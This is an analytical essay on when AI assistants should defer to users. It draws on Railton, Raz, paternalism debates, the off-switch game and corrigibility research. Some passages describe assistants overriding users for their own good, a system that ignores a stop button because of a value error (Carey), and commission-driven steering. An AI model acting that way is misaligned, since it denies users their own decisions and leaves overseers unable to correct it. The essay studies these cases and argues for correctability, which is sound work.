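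Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't make either option better overall, he can follow his inclination towards whichever is at the front without making a mistake. His choice then depends on the display, just as Joe's does. Infante and colleagues conclude that economists have assumed an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences appear once the shell's errors are removed. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent.

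An experiment with coffee mugs shows how hard it can be to identify the error. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. Other mistakes are clear, and Infante and colleagues accept that energy customers make one when they could have bought the same product for less. A personal agent that claims a $300 refund on a television corrects a mistake of this kind.

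*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. This avoids a doubtful psychological assumption, but several different sets of preferences may be equally coherent. For example, a student could consistently value a mug at either $3.12 or $7.12.

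Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare from choices alone. Roughly, their rule ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. It sets aside conditions such as the time of the choice or the order of the options, and treats conflicting choices as ambiguous. For example, suppose Ruth's app lets her choose what to have at midnight, sometimes in the afternoon and sometimes at midnight. If she picks one option in the afternoon and the other at midnight, the rule ranks neither above the other.

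| Options | Afternoon choice | Midnight choice | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel or kitchen video | Novel | Kitchen video | Ambiguous |
| Novel or travel video | Novel | Novel | Novel is better |
| Kitchen or travel video | Kitchen video | Kitchen video | Kitchen video is better |

The app can stop offering travel videos, but the rule doesn't settle whether to offer the novel or the kitchen video. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude some choices if they can justify it. An economist might exclude the midnight choice because temptation affects it, or the afternoon choice because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices cannot show which choice to exclude.

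In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) recommends that regulators defer by default to people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. To apply this to Ruth, someone still has to decide which of her choices is biased.

### Whether the reflective self comes first

Many systems designed to help people would exclude the midnight choice, because they would treat the reflective self, which makes the plans, as the real person and the impulsive self as noise. Kleinberg and colleagues do the same when they measure a user's gain. Neither Railton's theory nor the economics supports this as a general rule. The reflective self can be ignorant and confused too, and it is less well informed than A+.

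The rule is probably right about Tom's drinking. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two selves may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or for a former user who avoids anything that might start a relapse. Tom has tried to stop five times, and understanding his blood tests better would give him stronger reasons to stop. Tom-Plus would almost certainly want him to resist the craving at six o'clock.

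Suppose an accountant named Helen plans her week every Sunday. She lists German lessons, a course in tax law and letters for the residents' association, and tells her AI assistant that these are her priorities. Two or three evenings a week, she ends up playing the accordion with her neighbours instead, which she calls wasting time. If the assistant took her plans as what she really wants, it would mute the neighbours' messages and book the tax course.

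But Helen's stray pleasures would show what she cares about better than her plans do if she had copied those plans from what her parents used to praise. Suppose she is relieved whenever a German lesson is cancelled, but has kept playing the accordion through two changes of job and a divorce, and would miss it more than anything on her list. A Helen who vividly understood what it was like to spend an evening on each would want to keep the accordion, and might wonder why she was learning German.

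Helen's case also fits a point Infante and colleagues make about psychology. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slower, reflective one that evolved later. If the reflective system evolved to support the automatic one, there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. Helen would have little to base her plans on if she ignored what she enjoys.

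An assistant might find it hard to tell Helen from Tom, because both say one thing and do another, and both express regret. Tom takes steps to avoid drinking, whereas Helen keeps her accordion by the door, but that difference is an unreliable test because plenty of heavy drinkers keep a bottle within reach. A better test is whether their regret lasts when they learn more. Tom's should survive a frank talk with his doctor, while Helen's might fade if she saw that nobody was waiting for her to learn German. Ruth is somewhere in between. When she thought about her evenings, she decided to give up most of the videos, but also the improving books.

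### Evidence about an informed self

Suppose the assistant encourages Helen to play more music, and a year later she is glad it did. Her approval is some evidence that a better-informed Helen would have wanted this, because she now knows what a year of music is like. But the assistant's encouragement may have produced that approval. She also doesn't know what a year of studying German would have been like, and she might have been equally glad of that. Researchers could compare people who took each path, but if both groups were equally pleased, their approval would not show which path an informed person would have chosen.

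Stability helps rule out passing moods. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, even when the delivery time was the same. If Ruth gives the same answer before and after lunch, and in January and June, hunger and the weather probably don't explain it. But a mistaken idea of what one ought to want can also be very stable. Helen could go on making the same plans every Sunday for twenty years. And an answer may change because the person has learned something.

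The best evidence of what a better-informed version of a person would want would be that the person reaches the same answer however they receive the information. Railton suggests that someone could approach A+'s knowledge through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on their desires. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the desires they end up with, which he admits is a big "if".

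The statistician Leonard Savage provides an example in which the order may matter. He considered two choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage preferred the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, a combination that violated his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he picks. On the other 11, each choice is between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he changed his answer to the second choice and felt that he had corrected an error.

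Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it is the only correct solution. Someone who started from the second choice might have been more impressed that giving up one percentage point of probability multiplies the prize by five. They could then have kept that answer and changed the first. Both people would be consistent and have the same facts, but they would want different things.

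Researchers could test this with people considering teaching. They could randomly assign half to spend a week in a school and then study the figures on pay and dropout, and the other half to do these in the opposite order. A difference between the groups would show that order matters. Similar results would be less conclusive. If 60% of each group decided to teach, the order might have affected nobody, or it might have affected as many as 80% of people, with 40% who would teach only after one order, 40% only after the other, and 20% after either.

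To learn about Ruth herself, an assistant would have to give her the information in several ways over time, and each attempt would change her. Railton recognises this problem and calls for caution about claims that ignore it. If Ruth kept reaching the same answer, whether she had just left a classroom or just read about pensions, the assistant would have fairly good grounds for saying what a better-informed Ruth would want. If her answer kept changing with whatever she had learned last, there might be no fact about what a better-informed Ruth would want.

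## When it is reasonable to defer to the system

Suppose an assistant has good evidence about what a better-informed Ruth would want. It could make a forecast, advise her or decide for her, and each requires more trust than the one before. If it forecasts that she will run out of money before payday, she mainly needs to know how often such forecasts are right, because she still decides what to do. If it advises her to cancel a holiday, it also has to be roughly right about how much the holiday matters to her. If it cancels the holiday without asking, she has no chance to catch a mistake beforehand.

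People can mistake an AI system's advice for a forecast because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, these systems often phrase subjective judgements as though they were authoritative. "You can't afford this holiday" sounds like a calculation, but it usually includes a judgement about what Ruth should give up to pay for it.

Even a reliable forecast need not replace a person's own view. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects the theory that a sufficiently reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons, partly because AI systems often give no sign that they have failed. Lange thinks people should weigh the output with everything else they know. The film study supports this, since a member who had adopted the machine's forecast outright would have ignored useful information. But people can also weigh the output badly. If Ruth lowers the assistant's estimate of her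 bank balance because of a gas bill that the estimate already includes, she counts the bill twice.

### Raz's test for authority

Handing over a decision goes further, because the system's choice then replaces Ruth's. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer is that an authority has to serve the people who obey it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions, which for Ruth's assistant would be:

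- Ruth does better by the reasons she already has if she follows the assistant's instructions than if she relies on her own judgement.
- The matter is one in which doing better by those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- The instructions come from an attempt to weigh her reasons.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well and doesn't care about slides can reasonably follow the rule without examining the arguments for it. Ruth could defer in the same way to an assistant that schedules her bill payments. Her video app would fail the third condition because it chooses videos by predicted engagement. It would have no authority over her evenings even if its choices happened to suit her.

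The second condition protects choices that are better for people to make themselves. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. Ruth may therefore have good reason to choose her own career even if the assistant would choose a better one. Unlike Chang's argument about hard choices, this argument doesn't require the options to be on a par. It has less force for a patient who can no longer decide, because someone else then has to decide.

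Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They can then defer without giving up their own judgement, since they use it to recognise the authority. On this view, an assistant that secretly arranged Ruth's life would have no authority over her, however well it did. Kirby argues that Raz is inconsistent, because elsewhere he allows a government to act on true beliefs about the good that its citizens reject. Placani doubts that people can always tell whether the conditions hold. Ruth may have no common scale for comparing better-ordered finances with managing them herself. This is a serious problem for decisions of middling importance, but not for paying the gas bill or choosing a husband.

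According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Raz's account doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning if they can assess its record. They do need an independent way to assess that record. Ruth doesn't have one if the assistant manages her money and also writes the only report on how well it has done. The same article describes the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically gives someone legitimate authority. Ruth's doctor would make this mistake by taking away her phone.

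### Overruling people for their own good

Some systems could also act against a person's wishes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Philosophers have discussed similar questions about governments and doctors as paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them.

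Soft paternalists would interfere only when someone may not be choosing knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, a person is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn them in a language they understand. A soft paternalist would hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, a soft paternalist would let them, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop them.

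The best argument for going no further than soft paternalism comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote mainly about criminal law. In a passage Arneson quotes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg says that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so the person must decide what to do with it. The choice has to be voluntary enough, and it must be more voluntary when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. Ignorance, pressure and a mood that makes it hard to think clearly all make a choice less voluntary.

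If Ruth told her assistant at two in the morning to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant, Feinberg's view would support holding the order until after breakfast. If she understood the risks and confirmed the order, the assistant would have to go ahead, even if she would probably regret the decision at 60. Arneson explains that on this view the present self has authority over the future one, so young people are free to take up smoking even if they know that older smokers tend to regret it.

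Arneson's best argument for hard paternalism is that some people choose badly through no fault of their own, even when their choices can be fully voluntary. A rule against ever interfering suits good choosers, who need little protection, but leaves bad choosers worse off, and they tend to have worse lives already. Arneson adds that some interference takes away very little freedom. A law requiring seat belts restricts people much less than a government that makes everyone live by one religion.

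This is a strong argument against an absolute ban on paternalism, but a weaker one for letting an assistant practise it, because the assistant would have to identify the bad choosers and know what was good for them. It might class Helen as a bad chooser because she keeps playing the accordion when she had planned to study tax law. Soft paternalism could go wrong similarly if a system treated every choice it disagreed with as involuntary. One safeguard is to use only checks that the person can pass, such as asking them to confirm the order after breakfast.

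### When a machine should accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine does better by letting a person overrule it. Its example is a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow or veto it.

Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering moving her savings into an account that she can't touch for a year. It gives a 60% probability that this is worth +4 to her and a 40% probability that it is worth −5. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If the assistant asks, and Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the expected value is

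0.6 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 5 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*.

If Ruth is never wrong, asking is worth 2.4, because she allows the move when it is good for her and vetoes it when it is bad. Asking is better than acting until *e* reaches about 0.45, so the assistant should defer to her unless her answers are little better than coin tosses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does better if it is unsure whether its planned action would help or harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error.

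The reason to defer disappears when the system is certain. If the assistant were sure that the move was worth +4, asking would be worth 4 × (1 − *e*), which is less than 4 if Ruth could be wrong. Sometimes the system is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a system that is wrongly certain would also refuse to defer to an adult.

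### When the system is wrong about the person

The calculation also assumes that the system's probabilities are right. Suppose the assistant has them reversed, so the move actually has a 40% chance of being good for Ruth and a 60% chance of being bad, and her error rate is 0.5. The assistant calculates a value of 0.4 for acting and 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2 for asking, so it overrides her. The true value of acting is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.4. Asking would have been worth −0.7, and leaving her savings alone would have been worth 0.

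A system can also underestimate the person. If the original probabilities were right but Ruth was wrong only 10% of the time, asking her would be worth 1.96. An assistant that estimated her error rate at 50% would act without asking, which would be worth 0.4.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this problem with a simulated person who gives orders and sometimes makes mistakes. They proved that a robot with an accurate model of the person can do better than one that always obeys, because it can work out what the person wants and ignore the mistaken orders. But when the model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient and still eventually learned what the person wanted.

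For example, a video app that doesn't know about Ruth's sister might treat a request for her sister's shaky clip of a school canteen as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. A model with the right features nearly always can, so if the robot's model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

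Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a mistake in the system's values can make it ignore an order to stop. In one of his games, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the system values the −50 outcome at +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, and it ignores the stop button because it values stopping at 0. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. Since a game is worth at most 2 points, no strategy gives the person a positive expected score.

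If the programmers instead make the system obey the stop button whatever it calculates, the person can expect 0.9 points. This fails if the system can avoid situations where the person can press the button. Carey argues more broadly that people most need an off switch when everything else has gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the system having the right values. Meta's editable list of interests follows the same principle on a small scale, because a user's corrections override whatever the system infers.

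### When someone else pays

In the off-switch game, the robot is trying to benefit the person. Suppose instead that a bank pays the assistant's maker a commission worth 2 points whenever Ruth's savings move, and the assistant counts this as part of the value of moving them. Acting without asking is then worth 2.4 and asking is worth 3.6 − 4.8*e*, so the assistant defers only if Ruth's error rate is below 0.25. With a commission of 5 points, the assistant no longer counts even the bad outcome as a loss, so it has no reason to ask anyone who might be wrong. The commission makes the assistant less likely to defer to Ruth even though her judgement is no worse.

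A conflict of interest also pushes a system's mistakes in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many recommendations. People can allow for this if they know about it. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two savings accounts, one of which pays her assistant's maker, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the paying account is better for her. If an independent assistant that is right 90% of the time recommended it, the probability would rise to 79%. But if her own assistant always recommends the paying account when it is better, and 60% of the time when it is worse, its recommendation would raise the probability only to 42%. If it recommended the other account, she could be confident in the advice, because it would never do that when the paying account was better.

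Some legal scholars want companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers must act in their clients' interests because clients depend on them and can't easily check their work, and Balkin thinks people depend on online companies in a similar way. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty that would stop companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

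Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. They doubt that the company can also be loyal to its users if it makes its money by holding their attention. Doctors profit from their patients too, but their income doesn't usually depend on holding their patients' attention.

A court would also need some account of people's best interests. It could easily find that a hidden commission was disloyal, but it would struggle to say how many kitchen videos a loyal app would show Ruth. A broad duty might even encourage paternalism, if companies began refusing lawful requests to avoid lawsuits. A narrow duty to disclose payments, and not to use a profile against the person it describes, would prevent less harm but be much easier to enforce.

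### What developers tell their assistants

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that its document, the Model Spec, balances users' autonomy with precautions against harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* includes a commitment, under the heading "No other objectives", that its models should work for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment directly addresses the problem of the commission, but users can't easily check whether a model keeps to it.

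Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It allows for people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. According to a passage quoted in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend does them good and not because they feel compelled. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios that people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic".

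These documents leave some conflicts of interest in place. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the constitution ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then the users. A bank could therefore limit what Claude discusses with its customers, although the constitution says businesses may not turn Claude against the users it serves. Anthropic also admits that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution.

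*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) turns such principles into a test, scoring how well assistants leave important decisions to the user. An assistant loses eight points for making the decision or pushing hard for one option, four for steering the user subtly, and two for failing to say that the decision is the user's. An assistant that told Ruth to resign would lose points. But so could one that answered frankly when she asked for its opinion, even though a frank answer can still leave the decision to her.

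### Four conditions for trust

A person has good grounds for letting a system act for them if:

- it has done better than they would have done on similar matters, judged by outcomes they endorse;
- they can correct it, and the correction holds even when the system calculates that they are wrong;
- they can undo its mistakes at a bearable cost;
- nobody who pays for or controls it gains when they do worse.

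It is sometimes reasonable to hand a decision to a system that knows less than the person does. Ruth can let a recommender choose tonight's film, even though she could probably predict her own rating better, because choosing takes time and she can turn off a bad film after twenty minutes. Letting her video app fill every evening is riskier. She can undo any one choice by closing the app, but she can't get back a year of lost sleep, and the app's owner gains when she stays up. She could let it pick a video and turn off autoplay.

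A budget needs more care. Ruth could start by letting an assistant move up to $200 a week between her own accounts, with a week to reverse each transfer. To test it, she could toss a coin every Monday for three months to decide whether to follow its plan or her own, then compare the overdraft fees and ask herself which weeks' spending she was glad of. With six or seven weeks of each, she would notice only a large difference, but mistakes would cost her little. If the assistant did well, she could raise the limit. She should still decide how much to save and how much to spend on novels, and the assistant should ask before locking money away. It would also be better if she paid for the assistant herself than if a bank did.

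Suppose Ruth's sister is wondering whether to divorce her husband. She has not divorced before, so nobody can test a system on her past decisions of this kind. Data about other couples may not help much, because those who left and those who stayed may both be glad they did. She could not easily undo a mistake, and correcting the system afterwards would not restore the marriage. Even if a system met all four conditions, Raz's second condition would give her a strong reason to decide for herself.

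She could still ask it for advice and rely on its forecasts, such as what two households would cost. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes "What matters most to you here?" among the replies that turn users back to their own values. That is a good question for someone who is torn, but if a user has just said that her husband hits her, the assistant should tell her plainly that she may be in danger and help her reach people who can protect her. She would still decide whether to end the marriage.
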